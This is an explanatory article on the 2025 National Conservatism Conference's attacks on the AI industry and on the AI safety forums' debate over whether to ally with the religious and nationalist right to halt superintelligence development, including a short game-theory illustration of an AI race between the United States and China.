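# AI safety advocates and the American right after the 2025 National Conservatism Conference

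## The 2025 conference and how AI safety forums heard about it

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, advocates and forum writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, because they think humans could lose control of it and die out. Few of them are conservatives. In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychologist at the University of New Mexico, gave this warning at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of the nationalist and religious right. He then urged the AI safety community to look for allies there. An argument followed over whether people who want to stop a race to superintelligence should work with national conservatives, and on what terms.

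### National conservatism and its conference

National conservatism is a movement on the right that puts nation, religion, family and tradition above free markets and global institutions. According to The Hill's *What to watch in the National Conservatism Conference that's shaken the right*, the signatories of its statement of principles want tighter limits on immigration, the Bible in public life, and a national government ready to restore order in states that have lost it. They also support free enterprise, but say that "the free market cannot be absolute". That qualification is the important part for AI policy because it leaves room for the state to restrain an industry. Free-market Republicans such as Jeb Bush and Karl Rove responded with a rival statement based on individual liberty. The national conservative statement also had a signatory with ties to Silicon Valley, the technology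 investor Peter Thiel.

Yoram Hazony, an Israeli American philosopher, started the conference in 2019, and it has since met in London, Rome and Brussels as well as the United States. The fifth American edition, NatCon 5, ran from 2 to 4 September 2025 at a Washington hotel. According to Miller, about 1,200 people registered, including many Trump administration staff. Speakers included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, and several Republican senators. "Our friends are in power," Hazony told the audience, as the Washington Examiner reported in *National conservatives gather in Washington to consolidate movement* (2025).

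Admirers of the conference like to cite JD Vance as evidence of its influence. As a Senate candidate in 2021 he gave a NatCon speech calling universities the enemy, and speakers in 2024 proposed taxing university endowments. By the time of NatCon 5 Vance was vice president, the administration was cracking down on universities, and Trump had signed a higher endowment tax. This is a fair example of conference ideas becoming law, but Trump and the speakers wanted the same thing on universities, while most speakers were pushing against him on AI. The event was also smaller than its reputation suggested. *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025), an article in The Argument, reported perhaps a couple of hundred people at many of the main speeches, in a hall with about 1,000 seats. An AI safety advocate who went there could expect to meet officials' staff and conservative writers rather than large numbers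 of voters.

### The tech right and the populist right

People in Trump's coalition want opposite things from AI. The tech right, made up of technology founders, investors and officials allied with the president, favours fast development. It includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. The populist right distrusts large technology companies, and its leading voice is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of *War Room*. Many religious conservatives side with the populists on AI.

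For years the populists had attacked "Big Tech" with little resistance from their own side. After Silicon Valley backed Trump in 2024, those companies had allies inside the party. A writer for UnHerd called the two camps dynamists and preservationists, and noted that both appeal to independence. Dynamists want national independence, with America competing with China in advanced industry and rebuilding its factories. Preservationists want to protect personal independence, which they think digital distraction and the power of technology executives are eroding. It is possible to want both kinds of independence. In February 2025, *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025) told conservatives to welcome innovation while opposing technologies that undermine human goods, a narrower position than opposing AI as such.

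Brad Littlejohn, who co-wrote that manifesto, described the quarrel in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. On 4 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, attacked the AI companies at the conference. The same day, a few blocks away, two dozen technology executives had a private dinner with Trump at the White House. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to the president, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked Trump for being pro-business.

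The balance has shifted more than once since then. In November 2025, Axios reported in *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) that the populists were losing momentum as Trump embraced AI. By January 2026, a White House correspondent counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI, three of them united against the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible (Perrotta, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, 2026). In May, the Institute for Family Studies described in *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) an AI safety movement within Trump's base that could overtake the tech contingent in the White House. The institute is a pro-family think tank that has taken a side in this dispute, so its forecast should be treated with some caution. But Sacks had by then announced that he was stepping away from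 his White House role, which the populists could reasonably count as a gain.

### What the speakers said about AI

Earlier NatCons had also discussed technology, but mostly censorship and corporate size. In 2025 the subject was AI, and The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) lists the attacks on the tech right first.

In the first speech, Rachel Bovard, a vice president of the Conservative Partnership Institute and a board member of the foundation behind the conference, attacked transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. She argued that conservatism is about human dignity and human flourishing, so there can be no "transhuman conservatism". Her reasoning was religious. She said that dignity comes from a creator and that people who want to redesign human beings reject it. She also compared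 the technologists to the serpent in Eden. Moments later, as The Argument reported, she told the audience that the right should keep them in its coalition, because "short-term alliances are necessary". Her one condition was that conservatives be wary, because they had only just escaped from "fusionism", the old pact between free-market and religious conservatives, and she did not want them to stumble into another. Hazony was more charitable and warned against purges.

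Hawley made the longest case. He opened with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent, and took from the story that humans are creatures and should not try to be gods. The argument then ran in two parts:

- **Worth.** America rests on the worth of the common man. Transhumanists want to overcome common limits, and for Hawley that means replacing common people, above all those who live by bodily labour. His evidence was the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley leaned heavily on "a few".
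- **Liberty.** Smartphones, social media and the trade in personal data have moved power from the public to the companies for twenty years. AI would entrench that power and put millions out of work, including many of the country's 3.5 million truckers.

Hawley's step from Huxley to present-day AI developers is the weak part of his argument. He said that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", so no evidence about what developers want could count against this claim. His points about jobs and concentrated power don't depend on it.

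Hawley proposed ordinary legislation. He would reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, entering into contracts and advising on critical medical treatment. He would give people property rights in certain data and repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, chatbots would face strict standards to protect children, and states would stay free to regulate AI. He said nothing about extinction or humans losing control of AI. He came closest when he called for the government to inspect all "frontier" systems, the most advanced ones, which many AI safety advocates also want. When the text of the speech appeared on the EA Forum, the only commenter wrote that Hawley was less tuned in to existential risk than a typical effective altruist, but was at least resisting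 the AI lobby.

Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, criticised the most common argument for fast AI development, the need to beat China. He told a session on technology and the family that the government was asking Americans to give up everything for that goal, "including a happier future for your children and grandchildren". He also wanted the right to learn from labour unions, which have long experience of technological change. The Verge, the technology news site whose report later reached the AI safety forums, described learning from unions as a formerly heretical idea and linked it to Toscano's claim that Trump could become "the man who saved the future" by bringing the right and the unions together.

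Toscano himself described a different bargain in *How Trump Can Save the Future*, published in Compact that November. He borrowed the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea of a "double movement": market forces remake a society, and people organise spontaneously to protect what they had. Toscano wanted Trump to bring both movements into government and preside over a negotiation between them. Silicon Valley was already represented. Families, churches and workers would gain representation through a working group on technology and the family, a council linking the White House's science and faith offices, and a summit with the unions. According to Littlejohn's account of the session, Toscano made the same proposal there, so The Verge seems to have condensed it into a bargain between the right and unions. The difference matters to anyone who was hoping for a movement to halt AI, because Toscano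 was asking for a share in deciding how it arrives. He wrote in the essay that the protective response was not "doomer", the dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause catastrophe.

Others at the same session were even milder. Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, centered his remarks on the idea that nobody raises children without believing in a bright future. He added that the future he hoped for was fragile and that a tiny error could spoil it. The Foundation for American Innovation published his remarks as *Coming in for a Landing* (2025). Tim Estes, who runs an AI company, aimed his criticism at the large firms' business model.

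The industry's most outspoken defender was Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis and AI software to the military and other government agencies. On a panel about heroism, he compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller, speaking from the audience, told him that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

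Bannon closed the conference. The Verge quoted him as conceding that AI could have tremendous upsides, then calling it a bottomless pit with a downside "nobody understands". He objected to who was making decisions as much as to what AI might do. He did not want decisions for the country made by people in Silicon Valley whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, and the crowd applauded. The Daily Signal reported that in the same speech he demanded that America "hard decouple" from China starting the next morning.

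The Verge's reporter found that nearly every speaker was deeply suspicious of the technology industry. Some accepted that AI was here to stay and could do some good if controlled, while others said that further development would lead to "civilizational suicide".

### The forums and their politics

Much of the AI safety community's public debate takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum about rationality where people were debating superintelligence long before the subject was respectable. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that has funded much AI safety work. The two forums' memberships overlap.

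The best-known figure on the community's politics comes from AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In November 2024, after Trump's election victory, it published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong. More than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in its survey that year had identified as something other than conservative. The figure supports the claim that conservatives were nearly absent. People sometimes also take it to mean that the community is almost wholly on the left, but the 98% includes libertarians and centrists.

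AE Studio's staff had spent months pitching alignment to Republican lawmakers, with a very different message from the one Miller would bring to NatCon. They told lawmakers that safety need not slow anything down. Research that makes AI reliable also makes it more useful, they argued, so funding alignment would support American technological leadership. They also argued that an AI America cannot control would threaten its sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. Weak security at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property helped make the problem feel urgent. The staff asked for a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio reported real interest, although the evidence is its own account of private meetings. It also acknowledged that it does the kind of unconventional research it wanted the government to fund.

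It also advised against faking. The job needed genuine conservatives, its staff wrote, and not "people who are kinda pretending to be".

The tech right could accept this pitch, and AE Studio said that investors like Andreessen could. Toscano would have liked it less, because he regarded the race with China as the excuse for everything he objected to. So there were at least two conservative cases for AI safety, and they appealed to rival factions.

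### From The Verge to the forums

Most of the community learned about NatCon 5 from a news story. The Verge built its report around Miller's confrontation with Sankar and described Miller's talk, given a few hours earlier, as a call for a "literal holy war" on AI developers. By 6 September, the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano's employer, had posted the opening of the report on its website as *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025).

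On 8 September Remmelt (2025), a forum member who favours stopping AI development, posted excerpts on LessWrong in a linkpost also called *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*. He later changed the title, and he also posted the excerpts on the EA Forum. They covered the clash with Sankar, Toscano on China and the unions, and Bannon's closing remarks. They did not include the text of Miller's talk, which was not yet public, so readers were judging him on a few of his most combative sentences.

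The excerpts drew dozens of comments on LessWrong but only one on the EA Forum. Some LessWrong comments were about whether such allies could be trusted, and others were about Miller's conduct on social media. Miller joined in and complained that people were confidently judging a talk they had neither read nor seen. He said it had covered extinction risk and the arms race with China in some detail. The exchange was still going when a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September, and Miller brought the killing into a dispute with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, over whether words can be "aggressive".

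Around then the Financial Times ran its own article on the rift, headlined "Maga vs AI". On 11 September Miller published the full text of his talk on the EA Forum, with an introduction arguing that the community should seek allies on the right, and linked to it from the LessWrong thread.

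## The case for an alliance with national and religious conservatives

Miller called his talk "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), the forum post that contains the full text, lists five things he says it would ruin: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Only survival is a standard concern of the AI safety community. The other four are about what would happen if the technology worked roughly as its developers hope.

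### What Miller told the conference

He began with extinction. Engineers can inspect and debug ordinary software, but the leading AI systems are neural networks with over a trillion connection weights, and Miller said that reading the weights aloud would take a person about 130,000 years. Nobody knows how these systems really work or how to align them with human interests. He then cited people the audience might trust more than a psychologist: hundreds of AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of whom had warned of the danger. (He said that "every single CEO" of a major AI company had done so, which is too strong. Meta was missing from his list.)

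He said that most AI safety experts put the probability of doom at 20% or more, and that his own estimate was "well over 50%". In July he had told the podcaster Liron Shapira 50%, in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development* (2025). He compared building ASI to playing Russian roulette with the whole species, where the experts disagree only about whether the revolver holds one round or five, which means a risk of anywhere from 17% to 83%.

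This part of the talk appealed to parenthood and duty towards descendants. Miller has two toddlers and said dangerous ASIs could exist by the time they finish high school. The weakest claim in this part was that people generally become more pessimistic the more they know about AI. A reader on the EA Forum objected that many people who build advanced models know them well and are not alarmed. Miller then narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risk and safety. That version is easier to defend but proves less, since people who are already worried are more likely to study the risk.

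Miller had noticed that many listeners find extinction too speculative or too distant to care about. So for the rest of the talk he assumed that humanity survives, and asked what conservatives would get from the industry's best-case scenario.

Miller said that college students already use AI to cheat in every class, and that he had gone back to pencil-and-paper tests. He worried more about a superintelligent tutor that could explain anything to any child, because the company that trained it would choose the values it passed on. He expected those to be "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values" rather than family values and Christian faith. The conservative value at stake is parents' authority over what their children come to believe. This harm, unlike extinction, depends on who trains the system.

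He began his argument about work with immigration. He said conservatives in the administration wanted stronger borders against foreigners, yet were "giddy with delight" about alien intelligences multiplying in American data centres, which would take jobs and never assimilate. He then answered economists' usual reply that new technology creates new jobs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any task a smart human can do, at a competitive cost, so it could learn the new jobs too, faster than any person could retrain for them. This argument doesn't quite prove that everyone would be permanently unemployed. People might keep some work if computing power stayed scarce, but their wages could still be too low to live on.

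In Miller's account, the AI companies' plan for this is a vast welfare state funded by their taxes. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year, or nearly $60,000 for every American, and asked how long the companies would keep paying. He said husbands would stop being breadwinners and every child would become "a ward of the state". That language is aimed at people who value self-reliance and the family as an economic unit. The question of how long the companies would pay isn't especially conservative, though, and one EA Forum reader who dislikes national conservatism thought it should work even better on the left.

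In the section on marriage, Miller argued that AI companions that know everything, simulate every emotion and never demand fidelity would leave young people uninterested in each other, and that artificial wombs and robot carers would take over what remained of family life. He also said that he was chief science adviser to Keeper, a start-up that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children. That is a commercial interest, but it also helps clarify his position, which was to accept narrow AI built for one purpose and stop the development of ASI.

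Miller's last argument was religious. He cited Pope Leo XIV on AI's challenge to human dignity, then accused developers of idolatry. He said they had lost traditional faith and put their hopes in a "sand-god", an industry joke about silicon chips, which are made from sand. In his account, this god would be all-knowing and all-powerful but would offer no love, mercy or salvation. Miller was an atheist for decades and now calls himself agnostic. He included "Rationalists" among the god's believers, which many of his readers on LessWrong took badly.

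### The remedy

Miller wanted all ASI development to stop, everywhere and immediately. He called for strict regulation, treaties, the will to enforce them, and a campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build ASI. He asked conservatives to call ASI evil and to treat its developers as traitors to the nation, apostates from the faith, and a threat to children. The Verge used the words "holy war" for this passage, but they do not appear in his text.

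Miller told one LessWrong critic that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". He had set out the idea in an earlier essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, where he described a non-violent movement that would work through society, culture, politics and the economy. He argued that violence is almost always counter-productive because activists who use it lose their moral superiority. As an evolutionary psychologist, he expects the human instinct to condemn and shun people seen as evil to be very effective at suppressing their activities.

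His examples include nuclear power, some kinds of genetic engineering, behaviour genetics and research on intelligence. In the last two, he says, hostility from the left deterred students and cut off public funding. These are reasonable examples of stigma slowing a field down. But academic research depends on grants, journals and universities, which are all sensitive to disapproval, while AI companies get their money from private investors and customers. Stigma would probably have to affect them by making it harder to recruit, or by making politicians unwilling to be seen with them.

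### "China will build it first"

Miller expected many people to object that China will go ahead if America stops. He replied that the two countries are racing off a cliff rather than towards world domination, and that the only winner would be the ASI. He argued that an American ASI would ruin what Americans value, and that Xi Jinping could perhaps be persuaded that a Chinese one would ruin what the Chinese value and take power from the Communist Party. Once both governments see this, he said, they can "easily coordinate" on stopping, and neither will be tempted to cheat, because building ASI in secret would be suicide.

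A small example, with invented numbers, shows what this argument needs. Suppose a state believes that ASI would cause a catastrophe with probability p. If things go well, the state gains G, and if they go badly it loses L. When its rival is holding back, it will build if

(1 − p)G > pL,

which is the same as p < G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 100, the threshold is about 9%. A government that believes p is 5% expects to gain 4.5 by breaking a ban. One that believes p is 20% expects to lose 12. So the temptation disappears only if both governments believe that p is high enough, and it isn't sufficient for the danger to be real.

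What the rival does matters as well. Suppose further that a state loses 10 if its rival gets a working ASI first, that each has an even chance of winning a race, and that a second builder adds no extra risk of catastrophe. The expected results for one state are then:

| Believed probability of catastrophe | Both hold back | It builds alone | Both build | It holds back, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
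| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −20 | −28 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, each state does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race. At 20%, holding back is best if the rival also holds back, but building is still best if the rival builds (a payoff of −20 rather than −28), because a state that holds back faces the same catastrophe anyway. Miller is right that belief in the danger can make a stable halt possible, but it is doubtful that this would happen "easily." Each side would still need good evidence that the other had stopped, through inspections or some other form of verification, and Miller said little about that beyond calling for treaties and enforcement.

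Miller didn't spell out how the four best-case harms affect the decision to race. The extinction argument raises p, while the harms to education, work, marriage and religion lower G. If even a successful ASI would be a disaster, G is negative and no state gains by building alone, however small p is. If an American ASI would also be as ruinous as a Chinese one, the US has no reason to race even if China does. This gives conservatives who doubt the extinction risk their own reason to support a halt. But the people who decide have to share this valuation, and a defence official who wants a military advantage may see a large positive G despite the harm to marriage.

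### Miller's case to AI safety readers

The forum post put a different argument in front of the talk, addressed to people who already feared ASI. It has four premises.

The first argument was that any federal restraint on AI needed Republican support, because Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Miller counted the Supreme Court as theirs too. That holds only while the party keeps control. A longer-lasting argument would rest on the Senate, which gives thinly populated, mostly conservative states far more weight than their share of voters would.

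Miller also argued that accelerationists already had influence in the White House through lobbyists, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, and that officials would mainly hear from the industry if AI safety advocates stayed away.

The third premise was that these accelerationists had opponents inside their own coalition. Many conservative officials and legislators had voiced serious concerns about AI, and Miller said in the LessWrong thread that some conservative influencers were already advocating a pause, regulation and treaties. Advocates therefore didn't need to create opposition on the right. It is less clear how much of this opposition was to ASI in particular, since Hawley's speech was mainly about jobs and corporate power.

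Finally, Miller said that the AI safety community had neglected these people. AE Studio's survey in *Making a conservative case for alignment* supports him on politics. The gap on religion is almost as wide, with 86% of effective altruists in the 2019 EA Survey saying they were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Miller wanted to reach religious leaders as well as politicians, and mentioned a possible later post on raising awareness among the world's 2.5 billion Christians. He blamed the neglect partly on snobbery. He wrote that many people on the left assume Trump's supporters are too stupid to understand AI safety, and shut out anyone who seems to be on the right. He gave no evidence for this beyond doubting that Anthropic would hire an open Trump supporter for its safety team.

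If all four premises hold, an hour spent on conservatives should achieve more than another hour spent on audiences the community already reaches. That seems right to me, but it leaves open what to say to conservatives.

 

Miller based his arguments on what each audience already cares about. AE Studio had told Republicans that alignment research would help America win the AI race, but Miller told them that nobody could win it. When a LessWrong reader worried that he was turning AI into a partisan issue, he replied that he would give liberals a different talk, about the wealth gap between future AI trillionaires and unemployed people. He wanted arguments that would appeal about equally to people with different values. He judged his own attempt "pretty successful", citing good questions, interest from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*. This is some evidence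 that the audience was willing to listen, but not that anyone changed their position.

### Allies who need not be friends

Some forum readers accepted the case for outreach but disliked the people it would reach. "Do we need to ally with these people?" one asked on LessWrong. Another replied that an ally is different from a friend, citing America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and said that when someone sincerely offers to help save the world, "you hold your nose and shake their hand." *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026), a later EA Forum post, cited the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny as a precedent because he had worked with white supremacists against Putin.

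Navalny's coalition never removed Putin, but the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union did defeat Germany, which supports the claim that enemies can cooperate on one vital task. It is weaker evidence that they can cooperate for long. The alliance had a natural end in Germany's defeat and broke up soon afterwards, while a ban on ASI would have to last.

LessWrong users also debated how much the allies must agree on. One doubted that national conservatives would ever support technical safety research, the welfare of AI systems or several other causes popular on the forum. Habryka, who had criticised Miller's conduct, replied that almost none of those things mattered compared with not building AGI. Another reader was happy for conservatives to support a halt "for whatever reason", as long as somebody elsewhere understood the technical problems. On this view, the allies need to share only one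 demand and can have completely different reasons for making it.

Others saw more common ground. One commenter went through about a dozen complaints in The Verge's report and judged that only two were simple protectionism. The most promising complaints were the objection to unaccountable rule by Silicon Valley and the refusal to sacrifice everything to beat China. Neither requires a belief in superintelligence, and many people on the left would agree with both.

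Remmelt, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, wanted to build ties with several communities. He thought much of this work needn't mention ASI, because the idea is abstract, hard to act on and easy to confuse with other things. Advocates could start from what a community already objects to, such as mass surveillance or a giant data centre outside a rural town, and help people restrict it. He noted that Miller's talk lacked this wider outreach. But he defended the word "evil", because he thought a culture committed to not doing evil is harder to sway than one that weighs estimated risks against estimated benefits. He added that such a movement could itself cause harm and would need care.

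His approach lets people win something locally, but a town can defeat a data centre without slowing ASI if the company builds it somewhere else.

### Right-wing ideas as well as right-wing audiences

Miller translated the AI safety community's conclusions into conservative language. Richard Ngo, a former alignment and governance researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, went further in *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, arguing that the community should learn from the right because some right-wing ideas are correct about AI. A commenter whom Miller addressed as Richard linked to a "related post" in the LessWrong thread, probably this one.

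Ngo began with inequality, taking up a claim by the writer Nathan Cofnas that left-wing egalitarianism depends on a taboo about differences in cognitive ability between groups. That claim is heavily disputed, and one reader called the research behind it bogus, but Ngo's argument about the future does not require it. He expects much larger gaps to open between ordinary people and AIs, and between ordinary people and those who use AI best or alter their brains or genes. He argues that societies will then need institutions that work without rough equality of ability.

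The second idea was protectionism. A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one gets richer at first, but may find it hard to stop the larger country from gaining power over it. Ngo thinks the whole human economy will soon be in the small country's position, facing companies and products controlled by AIs. Trade barriers would slow growth, but he considers this acceptable when people are getting richer anyway and change is already too fast. The barriers would also let governments watch more closely how companies use AI.

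A reader objected that protectionist countries would fall behind, citing Qing China, which restricted trade and was later dominated by much smaller industrial powers. Ngo answered that America and China together are strong enough to deter everyone else from deploying power-seeking AIs. "The bottleneck is going to be trust between the two superpowers," he wrote. The 20% row of the table above involves the same difficulty, which Ngo discussed more openly than Miller did.

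Ngo took from national conservatism the distinction between a country winning and its citizens winning. A fully automated country could become rich and powerful without benefiting any of the people in it. A government that puts a particular group of people first has a reason to resist this that a government concerned only with output lacks. An Australian commenter, however, feared that a nationalist America with sole control of AGI would serve its own citizens at terrible cost to everyone else.

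Another reader asked why Ngo needed to call these ideas right-wing, since the label would provoke a political fight. He replied that the ideas rest on connected intuitions that people underrate, but agreed that next time he might explain this in the text and leave it out of the framing. The label has some use for an alliance because it shows conservatives that the community takes their thinking seriously, but it could also put off the left.

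By 2026 that worry about polarisation had become an argument for outreach to the right. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) criticised the AI safety community for operating behind the scenes and leaving a vacuum for lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. A commenter on the article, who also wrote the Substack essay *Strategic considerations for pausing*, agreed with much of this but thought its strategies could make stopping the AI race look like one more left-wing cause. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the EA Forum, likewise warned that a left-right split would mean "a lot of trouble", and looked for angles that would interest right-wingers.

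The Substack writer proposed two such angles for the populist right. One was extinction, which Miller had found many listeners shrugging off. The other was permanent dependence on a basic income, with no way for people to improve their lives through hard work. The writer argued that both are "very powerful horrors" to Trump's supporters if advocates describe them in those supporters' own terms. The writer cited the campaign against Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell federal land as a precedent, calling mass participation by Trump's supporters crucial, and added that a movement drawn only from the left would not move a right-wing administration. The land campaign is a better model than the Soviet alliance in one respect, since it joined American voters with different politics against a single proposal. But it defended land that people already used and knew, whereas ASI does not yet exist.

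## Objections to the alliance and to Miller's message

Some critics of an alliance shared its supporters' priorities. The LessWrong user dr_s was willing to grant that human survival matters more than liberal democracy, but still thought Trump's movement would make a bad partner because its interest in restraining AI might not last.

### Would the partners stay?

According to dr_s, much of the anger in The Verge's report was about AI systems disagreeing with conservatives, which a company can fix without making anything safer. Elon Musk had already launched Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and dr_s thought Sam Altman would make OpenAI's models preach conservatism too if the company's survival depended on it. dr_s expected that this would satisfy most of the critics and that the rest would be too few to matter.

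Grok also provides a little evidence against dr_s's prediction. One complaint in The Verge's report was about Grok's sexualised companions, so an "anti-woke" chatbot had not won these people over. Another commenter counted about a dozen complaints in the report. A politically friendly AI would address perhaps three of them: the suppression of conservative ideas, hostility to Christianity, and rule by executives with no national loyalty. It would do nothing about unemployment or addiction.

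The other worry was the movement's personal loyalty to Trump, which dr_s thought drove it more than any fixed belief. In dr_s's view, this gives an alliance "a single point of failure", because a large share of the allies would disappear if Trump decided that AI was good. Miller asked how many MAGA supporters dr_s had talked to about AI safety, and whether that was a decent sample. dr_s replied that the view was based on the speakers' quoted words and the movement's behavior on other issues.

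Miller's question was fair, but it didn't answer the argument. A better reply is that the NatCon speakers attacked the AI industry even though Trump had already decided that AI was good and had backed Stargate, a huge data-centre project. That is real evidence of independence among conservative writers and politicians, though it is weaker evidence about ordinary Trump voters. Miller's own commitment is weak evidence about either group because, as a commenter called ChristianKl observed, he already belonged to the AI safety community and is therefore unrepresentative of MAGA.

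dr_s would "definitely" have allied with the Catholic Church, which seemed likely to hold a coherent position, and with American Christian groups whose main motive was Christianity. This is closer to Miller's view than the exchange suggests, since he also wanted to reach religious leaders. The practical difference is whether advocates should start with churches or with Trump's political movement.

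### Would they want the same thing?

Another LessWrong commenter doubted that the two sides had a common aim in the first place. Most of the complaints at NatCon were about the use of AI in workplaces, schools and families. Laws against those uses would limit the adoption of AI systems, but companies could go on developing more powerful ones, so the commenter judged such laws "neutral to negative" for AI safety. (This may be too pessimistic. Customers' money helps pay for development, so broad limits on use would probably slow it somewhat.)

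The commenter thought two of the speakers' positions could help, namely their resistance to talk of an arms race and their support for antitrust action against Silicon Valley. But these positions already had support from both parties or leaned Democratic, and researchers who study bias in AI strongly endorsed them. The commenter therefore expected national conservatives to serve as occasional tie-breakers. The commenter accepted that this was useful in single-issue campaigns, but found it odd to prefer national conservatives to the bias researchers, who shared more of the AI safety community's aims.

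Habryka answered that allies need to agree only on not building AGI. The commenter replied that even this demand would have to apply internationally. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so governments could enforce a halt by monitoring and limiting computing power worldwide. The commenter did not expect nationalists, some of whom want the United States to leave the United Nations, to push for such a system with China. They might support a national ban, but then every other country would have to reach the same conclusion without any coordination.

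This is a serious problem for the alliance, because a halt in one country would leave the race going elsewhere. The alliance may survive it, since people can dislike the UN without rejecting every treaty. Ronald Reagan signed an arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that included on-site inspections, and Miller called for treaties on stage at NatCon. But Hawley's proposals were all domestic, and support for limits on American companies doesn't show that someone would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

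The two sides also disagree about what to do if nobody stops AI. The commenter wanted policies to counter the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments and companies will neglect people whose labour they no longer need. Such policies would probably involve redistribution, but Miller had told Sankar that the AI industry was planning "UBI-based communism" (UBI is universal basic income). One reader predicted that if 90% of people were out of work, conservatives would want redistribution like almost everyone else. A sceptic answered that the unemployed would have no power by then, because they could not strike and could hardly riot against armies of drones. If the sceptic is right, the allies would have to agree on redistribution well before mass unemployment, and calling it communism makes that harder.

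### Power and complicity

The same commenter thought national conservatives had too little power to be worth courting. They had recently lost to foreign-policy hawks over the strikes on Iran and to the tech right over H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers. The tech right also had leverage over them, because national conservatives care more about immigration enforcement than about restraining technology, and enforcement relies on companies such as Palantir. Miller said only that the NatCons had "substantial influence in Washington".

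Better evidence for Miller's side comes from earlier that summer. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht, a critic of popular campaigns, gave popular opposition much of the credit for defeating a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced that opposition, and 99 senators voted to strike the proposal. But Democrats opposed it too, so the episode also fits the description of national conservatives as tie-breakers. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing a ban on ASI, which would need the president's signature or a large majority in Congress.

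dr_s raised a moral objection as well. Miller had suggested that the community might care more about "leftist virtue-signaling" than about AI safety. dr_s replied that the issue was complicity in government acts that were "objectively illegal" and continued only because the people at the top ignored the rule of law. Although dr_s set this aside for the sake of argument, the price seemed acceptable only to someone who thought AI doom fairly likely. So a person who puts the risk at 50% could reasonably accept an alliance that a person at 2% would refuse.

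The degree of complicity also depends on what the ally gets in return. Signing a joint letter against one bill gives the administration very little, while campaigning for its candidates would help it do everything else it wants to do.

### Whom to stigmatise

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong user, had expected to strongly upvote *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* because reaching conservatives in their own language seemed laudable. But Sotala found that much of the talk consisted of "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. A listener Miller convinced would probably discount the people who had done the most work on technical safety and governance.

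Miller did not back down at first. He called stigma the main means of exerting social power and wrote that he saw "zero prospect" of technical safety work slowing reckless development. He said much of that work was "safety-washing", which makes AI companies look responsible while they carry on, and that the community was naive about this.

Habryka accepted stigma against people "responsible" for building AGI, but not against everyone "associated with" it, a phrase that could include engineers who work on self-driving cars or even people trying to stop AGI. He favoured a mixture of stigma, regulation and financial pressure on those responsible, and thought the top priority should be an accurate public understanding of the risks. Miller asked what people were supposed to do with that understanding. He said change would come too late if they waited for the next election and nudged their representatives.

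But he then told Habryka that his position was "very reasonable" and that he largely agreed. He said that only people trying to build a "Sand God" needed to be highly stigmatised, not developers of narrow AI. This considerable concession still left open what to do about safety researchers inside the leading companies, who may reduce the danger of a model while also helping the company to sell it.

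A commenter whom Miller addressed as Matrice questioned whether ostracism would work, since AI developers mostly socialise with other developers and like-minded technology enthusiasts and may care little about disapproval from everyone else. Matrice preferred a boycott of the large technology companies, because it is easier to ask people to change their browser or search engine than to shun someone they have never met. Miller thought hundreds of millions of people would never give up Gmail or Windows. Matrice answered that Miller had started from a scenario in which most of humanity believed ASI would probably kill them, and that people in that scenario could build and adopt alternatives quickly. Matrice's argument is stronger, because a public frightened enough to shun developers should also be willing to change its email provider.

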